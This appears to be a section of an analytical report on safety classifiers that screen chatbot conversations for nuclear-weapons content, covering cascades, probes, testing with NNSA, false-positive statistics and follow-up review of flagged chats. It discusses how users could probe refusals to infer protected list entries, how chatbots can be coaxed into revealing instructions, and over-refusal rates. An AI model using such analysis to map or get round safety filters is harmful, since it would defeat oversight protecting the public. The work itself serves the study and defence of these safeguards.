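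A probe contains only weights, which mean little without the model they belong to. The company therefore has to train a new probe for each new model.

| Method | Computing cost | Delay | Typical errors | What the running system contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Almost none | Not noticeable | Misses other wordings; flags innocent mentions | The words themselves |
| Similar meaning | Low | Very short | Flags neighbouring subjects; misses context | Entries converted into numbers |
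| Model with written policy | High | Longest, especially if it reasons first | Misreads vague or subtle rules | The whole policy |
| Trained classifier | Moderate, depending on its size | Short | Misjudges cases unlike its examples | Patterns learned from examples |
| Internal detector | Almost none | Not noticeable | Struggles with long texts; flags harmless science | Weights that fit one model |

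### Questions, answers and whole conversations

A filter can check what the user writes, what the chatbot answers, or both. Checking the user's message first can stop the chatbot from starting a forbidden answer. The input can be much longer than the answer because it may include earlier messages and uploaded files. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens.

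Checking the answer catches dangerous replies to innocent-looking questions. Chatbots usually display their answers as they write them, so the filter can't wait until the end. The 2025 output classifier gave a new score after every token and stopped the answer once the score passed the threshold. To see whether it acted in time, the team examined about 10,000 answers to attacks. In 117 of them, harmful information appeared before the classifier stopped the answer.

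The software around a classifier can also fail. During an earlier test, an error let people see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Separate checks on questions and answers can both miss a problem that is obvious when the two are read together. "About a hand's width" seems harmless until you know the question was about reeds on a kite. In the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the question. Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50 percent more to run.

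Some patterns appear only across several conversations. A builder might ask about reeds on Monday, frames on Wednesday and string on Friday. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, in that case to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic also checks conversations after they take place. These checks can use more powerful classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply, but they come too late to stop the first answer.

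### Cheap checks first

Almost all messages are harmless, so running the best available classifier on every one would waste most of the computation. Companies therefore use cascades, in which a classifier that needs little computation checks every message and sends doubtful cases to one that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags lead only to a second check, not a refusal.

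Suppose 50 kite builders and 1,000 law-abiding flyers write to the chatbot. The first check passes 49 of the builders and 100 of the flyers to the second, which flags 46 builders and 5 flyers. If the first check uses a hundredth as much compute per conversation as the second, running them in sequence uses about 15 percent as much compute as running the second check on everyone. But the second check can't catch the builder the first one missed, because it never receives that conversation.

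Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The first model used about a third as much computing as the second to check the same traffic, and it passed on roughly 10 percent of what it checked. If checking everything with the second model would have taken 100 units of computing, the first model used 33 and the second used 10, so the first accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's computing.

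The team then replaced the first check with a probe, which requires almost no extra compute. In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a trained classifier, and the system combines their scores. This works better than using the classifier's score alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. Their system relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. When it sent about 8 percent of cases to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone, although the margin of error was wide.

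The first check can look for a subject rather than for misuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a first check that only determines whether a conversation is about biology. This design could suit a controlled list particularly well, because a company could train the first check to recognise nuclear topics from public text alone and use the list only in the second. Most of the system would then contain nothing sensitive, and only a small share of conversations would reach the second check.

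### What the published filters cost

The first Constitutional Classifiers that outsiders tested were far too strict, refusing about 44 percent of traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues reduced this to about 1.7 percent with better training. A later version that looked only for chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. It stopped over 95 percent of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for Claude alone.

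The 0.38 percent figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The rate was higher in a set of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 3.4 percent on top of Claude's own refusals. They wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one general exam and 26 percent of those in a much harder exam for specialists. A nuclear filter could well also cause the most trouble for the people who know the subject best.

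The table shows how costs and refusals changed as Cunningham and colleagues developed the 2026 version. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
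| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The cost saving is large and plausible, because the expensive classifier rarely runs. Anthropic estimates in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the final system would add about 1 percent to the cost of running one of its larger models.

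The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the two figures come from systems with different rules. In the 2026 paper's comparison, the drop is from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one. The final figure comes from a month in which the system ran on real traffic without acting on its results. It counts every conversation the system would have refused, including some it may have been right to refuse.

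The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

### What a filter gives away

Users can learn something from a filtered chatbot's refusals. If the kite chatbot discusses string, glue and launch angles but never reed spacing, a patient user might guess that reed spacing is the problem most builders fail to solve. The filter would then reveal some of the information the inspectors wanted to protect by controlling the list.

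How much a refusal reveals depends on the wording of the entry. Suppose the filter used the inspectors' classified version and stopped only messages that mentioned setting reeds nine fingers apart. A user who asked about seven, eight and nine fingers would get two answers and a refusal, and the refusal would confirm that nine is the secret spacing. If the entry covers all questions about reed spacing, the chatbot refuses right and wrong guesses alike, so the user learns that spacing matters but not what it should be. A company that uses a controlled list should therefore be wary of making its filter too precise, even where precision would spare some innocent users a refusal.

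It also helps if the chatbot gives the same short refusal for every entry, without showing a score or naming the rule. Claude also declines some requests because of its own training, so a user often can't tell whether a filter caused a particular refusal. But a student whom the filter stops by mistake gets no explanation and has little idea how to rephrase the question.

A filter that only records its flags doesn't show users what it flagged. Anthropic introduced its nuclear classifier as a way to monitor part of Claude's traffic. If the classifier flags a conversation for later review and Claude answers as usual, the user gets no refusal that would help them work out what triggers the filter. If Anthropic later closes the account, the user can infer that something was flagged, but by then many messages could have been the cause.

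Where the filter runs matters even more. If people could download the classifier, they could test it as often as they liked without anyone noticing. When it runs on the company's servers, every test goes through an account, so the company can limit attempts or investigate a suspicious series of them. Users also can't inspect the list or the classifier's weights.

The list should also stay out of the chatbot's instructions, because users can sometimes persuade a chatbot to repeat them. When OpenAI tested whether its policy-reading models would keep such instructions secret from users, the larger model scored 99.3 percent and the smaller one 86.7 percent. OpenAI does not intend these models to talk to users directly, and a separate filter whose output users never see largely avoids the problem. But if the filter writes out its reasoning, it may repeat entries from the list, so the company has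 to protect any record of that reasoning as carefully as the list.

OpenAI can let anyone download its models because the policy is a separate file, which each company can keep private. But if a classifier is trained on a controlled list, someone with a copy could run thousands of invented messages through it and work out roughly what it flags. The cautious course is to protect the classifier like the list, which is easy enough on the company's own servers but makes the classifier difficult to share.

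## Testing the filter when neither side could show its data

Anthropic needed to know how often its nuclear classifier was wrong before relying on it. The usual test is to have experts label real conversations as concerning or benign, then compare their labels with the classifier's. Anthropic couldn't show its conversations to NNSA's experts because it had to protect its users' data. NNSA could instead have tested the classifier with the questions its weapons scientists would find most alarming, but many of those questions would probably be classified, so Anthropic's engineers could not have read them to find out why the classifier made mistakes.

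*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this general difficulty the "mutual privacy problem" and argues that current methods do little to protect the evaluator's secrets. Most evaluators mainly worry that a company that has seen the test questions could train its model to pass. NNSA also had to worry about revealing nuclear weapons information.

### Invented prompts with expert labels

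The two sides agreed to test the classifier on synthetic prompts. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts, which the company used to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and the two sides repeated the process.

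Suppose the kite inspectors give their chatbot company the example "my kite goes quiet when I add more reeds, what am I doing wrong?" The company can write dozens of variants that change the wording, the language or the part of the kite, along with harmless prompts such as a question about an accordion that has gone quiet. The classifier scores all of them, and the inspectors review the results. The company has labelled a question about boiling string as harmless, but only builders of humming kites boil their string, so the inspectors correct the label without telling the company why.

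Even this correction reveals to the company that boiled string matters. After enough corrections, the company could piece together part of what the inspectors know. NNSA would have faced the same problem, so its comments on the test may have needed as much care as the list itself.

Anthropic did not say whether NNSA's experts labelled the prompts before they saw the classifier's scores. If the experts saw the scores first, they may have been inclined to agree with the classifier in doubtful cases.

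### The August 2025 results

The test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop. The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and none of the benign ones, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct.

Anthropic's announcement gives percentages rather than counts, but these are enough to estimate the share of prompts that were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the misses made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful.

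The number of misses must also be a whole number. If there were between 300 and 330 prompts in total, 12 is the only number of misses that fits the published percentages, and the total must have been between 312 and 320. About 80 to 90 of the prompts were benign. The table shows one set of counts that fits.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
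| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 219 | 97 | 316 |

These counts are an inference. They assume that the percentages and FedScoop's "more than 300" describe the same round of testing.

The 96.2 percent accuracy depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts had been harmful, a classifier with the same detection and false-positive rates would have been 99.5 percent accurate. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73 percent on Anthropic's test. The detection and false-positive rates are therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

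With about 231 harmful prompts in the test, chance alone means the classifier's true miss rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent. It also matters which prompts it missed. If the 12 misses were scattered over many subjects, a weapon maker who asked several questions would probably trigger a flag eventually, but if all 12 concerned the same subject, the classifier might miss almost every question about it. Anthropic has good reason not to publish that breakdown, since it would show people which questions would go undetected.

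### What no false alarms can prove

A perfect score on 85 benign prompts does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of all benign prompts like those in the test. Each prompt then has a 1 − *p* chance of passing, and the chance that all 85 pass is (1 − *p*)^85. If *p* is 1 percent, the classifier has a 43 percent chance of completing the test without a false alarm.

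Statisticians often ask how high the true rate could be before a perfect score would become a surprise, by convention something that happens at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^85 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/85) ≈ 0.035

At 95 percent confidence, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 3.5 percent. The limit would be 3.7 percent with 80 benign prompts and 3.3 percent with 90.

Anthropic wrote that the result suggested its system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test used too few prompts to support that conclusion, and the classifier later flagged some harmless conversations in real use.

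Even the 3.5 percent limit assumes that the prompts were independent of each other, and prompts generated from a smaller set of examples may not be. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes the same problem in a test of a system that screens plans for editing the human genome. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03 percent on its false refusal rate if every plan counts as an independent case. But the plans came from only three templates, and the limit rises to 63.2 percent if each template counts as one case.

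The same formula shows how much this could matter for the nuclear classifier.

| Independent benign prompts, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 85 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If Anthropic's benign prompts were variations on 20 basic questions, and variations of the same question tended to pass or fail together, the limit would be closer to 14 percent than to 3.5. Anthropic did not say how many basic questions it started from. More variations on the same questions would not help much. The company would need new questions, preferably from people who had not written the old ones.

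### One source for the list and the test

NNSA supplied both the indicators behind the classifier and the examples behind the test. Both probably drew on the same year of red teaming, so a gap in one could easily be a gap in the other. Suppose the kite inspectors have only ever built frames from bamboo and haven't thought of wire. Neither their list nor their example prompts would mention it, so the classifier could get a perfect score and still miss every builder who asks about wire.

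Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity in one part of their system, which rates how dangerous it would be to insert new DNA at a particular gene. They tested that part on genes known to cause cancer when disrupted in this way, leaving out any that appeared in the source they had built it from. Given one such gene and one other gene, it rated the cancer-causing one as more dangerous about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A nuclear classifier might do much better on unfamiliar material, but we can't tell from the published test.

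Synthetic prompts also tend to be clearer than real ones. Anthropic acknowledged that its test data consisted of clear examples, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". The company said the classifier still performed well on real traffic but gave no figures.

Some of this clarity is deliberate. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes how researchers generated conversations about cyberattacks and chemical harm to train classifiers. They had a language model invent ten users who could plausibly be either innocent or malicious. For each pairing of these users with 200 scenarios, they requested 15 harmful and 15 harmless conversations, for up to 60,000 in total. Although the users were ambiguous by design, the researchers instructed the model to "avoid grey areas".

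A test that excludes conversations experts disagree about will make the filter look better than it is, because the filter will probably make most of its mistakes on those conversations. The researchers wanted to exclude them because, if experts can't agree on whether a conversation is harmful, nobody can say whether the filter labelled it correctly.

Repeating the cycle could also make the classifier look more accurate than it is. If Anthropic corrected the classifier's mistakes and then reran the same prompts, the later scores would partly reflect corrections for those particular prompts. Setting the threshold from the test results would have a similar effect. For example, if the highest-scoring benign prompt got 0.61 and the engineers then set the threshold at 0.62, that test would be guaranteed to show zero false positives. Anthropic did not say whether it wrote new prompts for each round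 or how it chose the threshold, and it described the testing as preliminary.

### The unannounced check

Other evidence does not depend on the synthetic prompts. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, some of its red teamers were doing routine tests of the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic says it correctly identified their prompts as potentially harmful.

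The testers didn't know about the classifier, so they could not have tailored their prompts to help or defeat it. The check also showed that the classifier worked on live traffic. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or whether the classifier had missed any. The company would see flagged prompts automatically, but someone would have to search the testers' records to find any that had passed. Deliberately concerning prompts are also probably among the easiest to recognise, since a real weapon maker would have reason to sound harmless. Because all the prompts were concerning, the check provided no information about false alarms.

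### What a stronger test would need

A more convincing test would use prompts from new writers. NNSA could ask experts who had never seen the indicator list to write the harmful prompts, and reactor engineers, hospital physicists and historians to write the benign ones. Two experts could label each prompt independently, without seeing the classifier's score. Prompts they disagreed on could form a separate group, so that the unclear cases would at least be visible. Anthropic would have to finalize the classifier and its threshold before the test began.

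The benign prompts should include some that closely resemble the harmful ones. For the kite company, one prompt in a matched pair might be about how to stop the reeds on a kite from drowning each other out, and the other about how to do the same on an accordion. A classifier that responds only to mentions of reeds would misclassify one of them.

NNSA would ideally keep its prompts secret from Anthropic, and doing so has become easier since 2025. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written by Google DeepMind staff, describes a test in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. Both sides put their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even while processing them. The evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts,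 according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

Anthropic had tried a similar arrangement with OpenMined and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. That trial showed what the software still lacked, but it used only public material. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Claude, and the questions came from a public biology dataset.

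Isaac and colleagues suggest that double-blind tests could suit sensitive evaluations by government bodies. To test the nuclear classifier, NNSA could put controlled but unclassified prompts into an enclave and let Anthropic see only the totals. NNSA would still have to keep classified prompts on computers cleared for them, so for those it could install a copy of the classifier in a secure environment, as it had already done with Claude, and report only how many prompts the classifier missed.

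Anthropic could learn from totals how well the classifier worked, but not how to improve it. It would still need prompts it could read, so the secret test could only supplement the synthetic one. An enclave would not solve the problem of users' privacy either. Although a computer can score a real conversation without showing it to anyone, a person has to read it to decide whether the score was right. Anthropic could partly address this by writing synthetic versions of the real conversations that had been difficult for the classifier and asking NNSA to label those.

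The test should also cover the whole system, because a classifier can only catch conversations that pass through it. Anthropic first ran the nuclear classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If that was 20 percent, a classifier that detected 94.8 percent of the concerning conversations it screened would have caught about 19 percent of all concerning conversations. Gaps can also be accidental or go unnoticed. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed this gap, which affected platforms through which about 50,000 people had access to the models.

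### Outside testers and later evidence

Nobody outside the partnership can repeat the 2025 test, because the list, the prompts and the classifier are private. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found weaknesses in some of the company's other classifiers, before and after deployment, and how its engineers used those findings to improve them. Anthropic also tests its chemical and biological classifiers through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. A nuclear bounty would be harder to run, because someone with a clearance might have to judge whether an answer was dangerous.

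The two governments' testers also assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Anthropic's summary of their work lists nuclear capabilities and the company's stricter safeguards among the subjects covered, but does not specifically mention the nuclear classifier. The same document links to the August 2025 announcement in its discussion of weapons risks.

Further rounds of the original test would depend on NNSA. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. If NNSA stopped checking labels, Anthropic could still test new versions of the classifier on the prompts the agency had already checked. But the more often its engineers tuned the classifier to those prompts, the less a good score would show about how it handled others.

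## False alarms in real conversations

About three quarters of the prompts in Anthropic's 2025 test were harmful. In real use, nearly everyone who asks Claude about a nuclear subject has an innocent reason, so a classifier that does well on such a test can still raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are concerning. This base rate is an assumption, since neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published a real one. At the 94.8 percent detection rate from the test, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it flagged 0.1 percent of the benign conversations, it would add about 1,000 false alarms. About 9 percent of its flags would then be correct.

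The test was too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.5 percent. At that rate there would be about 35,000 false alarms, and precision would be about 0.3 percent, so a reviewer would read about 370 flagged conversations for each concerning one.

### When almost everyone is innocent

The general formula divides the true alarms by all the alarms:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. In the example, *b* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.948 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 0.087, or about 9 percent. The table shows how much the answer changes with the base rate for the same classifier.

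| Base rate | Precision if *f* is 0.1% | Precision if *f* is 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.03% |

False alarms are easy to miss in a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. If the classifier had flagged 3.5 percent of the benign prompts in Anthropic's test, it would have made about three false alarms and about 219 correct flags, for a precision of about 99 percent.

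Overall accuracy is no more useful here than it was in the test, because a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.99 percent of the million conversations correctly.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps precision. If the classifier caught all 100 concerning conversations instead of 95, precision would still be about 9 percent, but halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 16 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same point about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm,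 even if there were few enough to investigate.

The Department of Energy has faced this problem before, in screening its own employees. Worried about security at its national laboratories, it asked for a study of whether polygraphs could identify spies, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The full study, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), includes an example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a test more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. Depending on the threshold, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who failed would be innocent. If 10,000 criminal suspects took the same test and half were guilty, 2 to 17 percent of those who failed would be innocent.

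AI tools have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines language models that check papers for false citations. If 2 percent of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be wrong. The paper also notes that, at any base rate, the tool with the higher ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate has the higher precision. A test like Anthropic's can therefore help engineers choose between two versions of a classifier, provided the rates it measures also hold for real conversations, but it doesn't show how many real flags will be wrong.

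Half the flags in the example would be right if the false-positive rate were about 1 in 10,000. Showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would require testing the classifier on more than 30,000 independent benign prompts without a false alarm, and Anthropic's test had about 85.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The table gives three invented settings for the same million conversations.

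| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 35,000 | 0.3% |

The high threshold has the best precision, but it misses 30 concerning conversations. Moving to the middle threshold catches 25 of these but adds 900 false alarms, or 36 for each extra catch. The move is worthwhile if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 8,500 false alarms for each extra catch.

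The same reasoning gives a rule for any score. Let *L* be the number of times more common a score is among concerning conversations than among benign ones. The filter should flag a conversation with that score if

*L* ≥ (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

The last part of the rule is the number of benign conversations per concerning one, 9,999 in the example. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the score must be about 100 times more common among concerning conversations than among benign ones. If concerning conversations were ten times rarer, that figure would rise to about 1,000. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses an equivalent rule to choose cut-offs for a measure of liver stiffness.

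The rule can justify acting on a flag that is probably wrong. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any conversation with at least a 1 percent chance of being concerning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more.

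Engineers who set a threshold without weighing misses against false alarms still make an implicit judgment about how bad each is. One popular method picks the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the relative weight this method gives to misses and false alarms depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. In the table, it would select the low threshold, which produces 35,000 false alarms.

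### Costs that nobody can state

Nobody knows how much harm to expect from a missed conversation, and no data could settle which guess is closest. Most people who ask a concerning question will never build a weapon, and some could find the answer elsewhere. A miss therefore carries a tiny chance of enormous harm, and small changes in the estimate of that chance make a large difference. Suppose a nuclear disaster is as bad as a billion false alarms. If one missed conversation in a million leads to a disaster, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the middle threshold is best. At one in a hundred million, a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, and the high threshold is best.

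The harm from false alarms is also hard to measure. They use up reviewers' time, expose private conversations to strangers and, if the filter blocks answers, leave a student without help. The National Research Council concluded that there was no scientific basis for putting the different harms and benefits of polygraph policies on one numerical scale. It advised against trying to calculate the right policy and said that elected officials or their appointees should make the trade-off.

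The base rate is uncertain as well. Anthropic could estimate it by reading a random sample of conversations, but if the rate is 1 in 10,000, staff would have to read an average of 10,000 private conversations to find one that is concerning. The rate also depends on what the company screens. It would be far lower across all of Claude's traffic than among conversations about nuclear subjects, although most of the extra conversations would be about cooking or computer code and easy to dismiss.

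Still, a company can choose sensibly without knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, the middle threshold is the best of the three if a miss is anywhere from 40 to 8,000 times as bad, so people who disagree widely about the danger could agree on it. Knowing only which error is more important to avoid is too little for something this rare, although Smits says it is enough. Almost everyone would agree that a miss is worse, but any of the three thresholds could be right depending on how much worse it is.

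A company can also make false alarms less harmful, for example by sending flagged conversations to a second check instead of refusing them, and then choose a lower threshold. Whichever threshold it chooses, it should write down the trade-off. A manager who chooses the high threshold because the team can read only 200 conversations is treating a miss as less than 36 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

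Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in 2026 with the biology filters on its model Claude Fable 5. When a filter flagged a question, an older and less capable model answered it. At launch the filters diverted almost all biology questions, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company's tests had found that the model could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon, so it had reason to treat misses as very serious. Anthropic said in June that it was being more conservative at first, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026).

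In August, Anthropic reduced these diversions by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, rather than just changing the threshold. Better rules can reduce false alarms without letting additional dangerous questions through, but the 85 percent figure doesn't show whether these rules did, because it counts all diversions, including any that were justified.

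### News from the Middle East

The nuclear classifier's known false alarms occurred after Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic did not say which events they were, but it published its account two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

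A big news story can lower precision in two ways. It adds many benign conversations, so the base rate falls. These conversations also sound more like weapons work than a student's homework does, so the false-positive rate rises. Suppose 200,000 conversations about the news joined the million in the example, and the classifier flagged 1 percent of the new ones. That would add 2,000 false alarms and lower precision from 9 percent to 3 percent within days, without any change to the classifier.

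Test prompts written before such an event can't cover it. Axelsson warned in 1999 that detectors built on fixed patterns would go wrong when harmless behaviour changed in ways their designers had not foreseen. Broadening a pattern to catch more variations of an attack would increase this risk.

Anthropic did not publish the number of flags or the share that were wrong, so outsiders can't work out the classifier's precision on real traffic. The news conversations show that the classifier, which had no false positives in the test, did produce them in real use, but they don't show how often.

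### Reading flagged conversations together

Anthropic used a method called hierarchical summarisation to identify the news conversations as harmless. A language model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the company developed the method for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from someone faking clicks on advertisements, and only the pattern across many requests shows which.

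The model first summarizes each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effects outside the chat. The model then processes hundreds of summaries at once and writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The report describes the different kinds of use, assigns a level of harm based on written guidance, and cites the exchanges that support this assessment. If the report looks worrying, a staff member reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others.

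Suppose police seize a humming kite at the border and the story is widely reported. Two users ask the kite company's chatbot the same question, how the reeds on such a kite keep from drowning each other out, and the classifier flags both. The first user's other flagged conversations are about the arrest, the smuggler's likely sentence and whether parliament will change the law. The second user's are about glue, string tension and where to buy reeds in bulk. A summary of each user's conversations makes it easy to tell the newspaper reader from the likely builder.

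Sumers and colleagues designed the method partly to find harm that isn't apparent in any single exchange. In the nuclear case, it instead showed that conversations that looked alarming individually were innocent. Anthropic did not say whether it grouped the conversations by user. Grouping conversations from many users could also have helped, since a sudden wave of similar questions on the day of an air strike is probably about the strike.

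Some evidence suggests that the summaries are reliable. Anthropic staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged that 96 percent were accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. But these exchanges involved operating a computer, and a summary of a nuclear conversation might depend on a technical detail that is easier to lose. Sumers and colleagues also found the reports on overall patterns highly reliable, but gave no figure.

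### What a second check can do

Suppose this second check keeps 95 percent of the true alarms and clears 99 percent of the false ones. These rates are invented, because Anthropic has not published any for nuclear conversations.

| Conversations | Concerning | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 90 | 10 | 90% |

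The second check raises precision from about 9 percent to about 90 percent but misses five more concerning conversations. It is no more accurate than many tests that would fail on the full million conversations, and used alone it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. It works well here because the classifier has already removed most of the benign conversations, so about 1 in 12 of the remaining conversations is concerning, rather than 1 in 10,000.

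The second check can't fully make up for a poor classifier. With a false-positive rate of 3.5 percent, the classifier would flag 35,000 benign conversations, and the second check would fail to clear 350 of them. Precision would be only about 20 percent.

### Mistakes that both checks share

The calculation assumes that the second check clears benign conversations the classifier flagged by mistake as reliably as it clears other benign conversations. The National Research Council notes that combining tests in this way requires them to be independent. Two checks that use the same list and similar language models may well misjudge the same conversations.

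Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alarms come from historians who discuss old weapons programmes in detail, and the second check clears only half of these. That would leave 100 historians and 8 other people wrongly flagged, and precision would be about 45 percent instead of 90. Most of the remaining false alarms would fall on historians, who would have good reason to complain even if the overall rate looked low.

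Shared mistakes can also cause misses. If NNSA's list left out a subject, a summariser that relied on the list might clear a conversation about it that the classifier had flagged for some other reason. Anthropic's summariser is partly protected against this because it is instructed to report obviously harmful use even when the written guidance doesn't mention it. In the computer-use work, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the guidance did not specifically cover.

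The second check should ideally be done without the classifier's score, as should experts' labelling of test prompts. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who saw earlier examiners' results would agree with each other more often but would probably be less accurate. Giving a summariser only flagged conversations already reveals something about them, but the classifier's scores can still be withheld.

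Adding more detectors doesn't always help either. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares ways of spotting AI-generated images. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, about 13 percent of the images flagged by a combination of detectors would be AI-generated, compared with 57 percent for one detector on its own. The combination's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

### Too late to stop an answer

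Hierarchical summarisation works on past conversations, so the chatbot may have already explained how to space the reeds by the time the company learns that a user is building a humming kite. The method also can't help with a new user's first question, because there is no history to summarise.

A filter that has to stop answers needs a second check that works while the chatbot is writing. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built does this, but it evaluates one exchange at a time, so it would not account for a user having spent the week asking about the news. Many of its refusals could also be mistakes, even though it would have refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. If 100 of those million were concerning, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be wrong.

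Kramár and colleagues let the first detector decide alone when its score is very high, which saves time. But when the danger is rare, the upper threshold has to be extremely strict, because most high-scoring conversations may still be benign.

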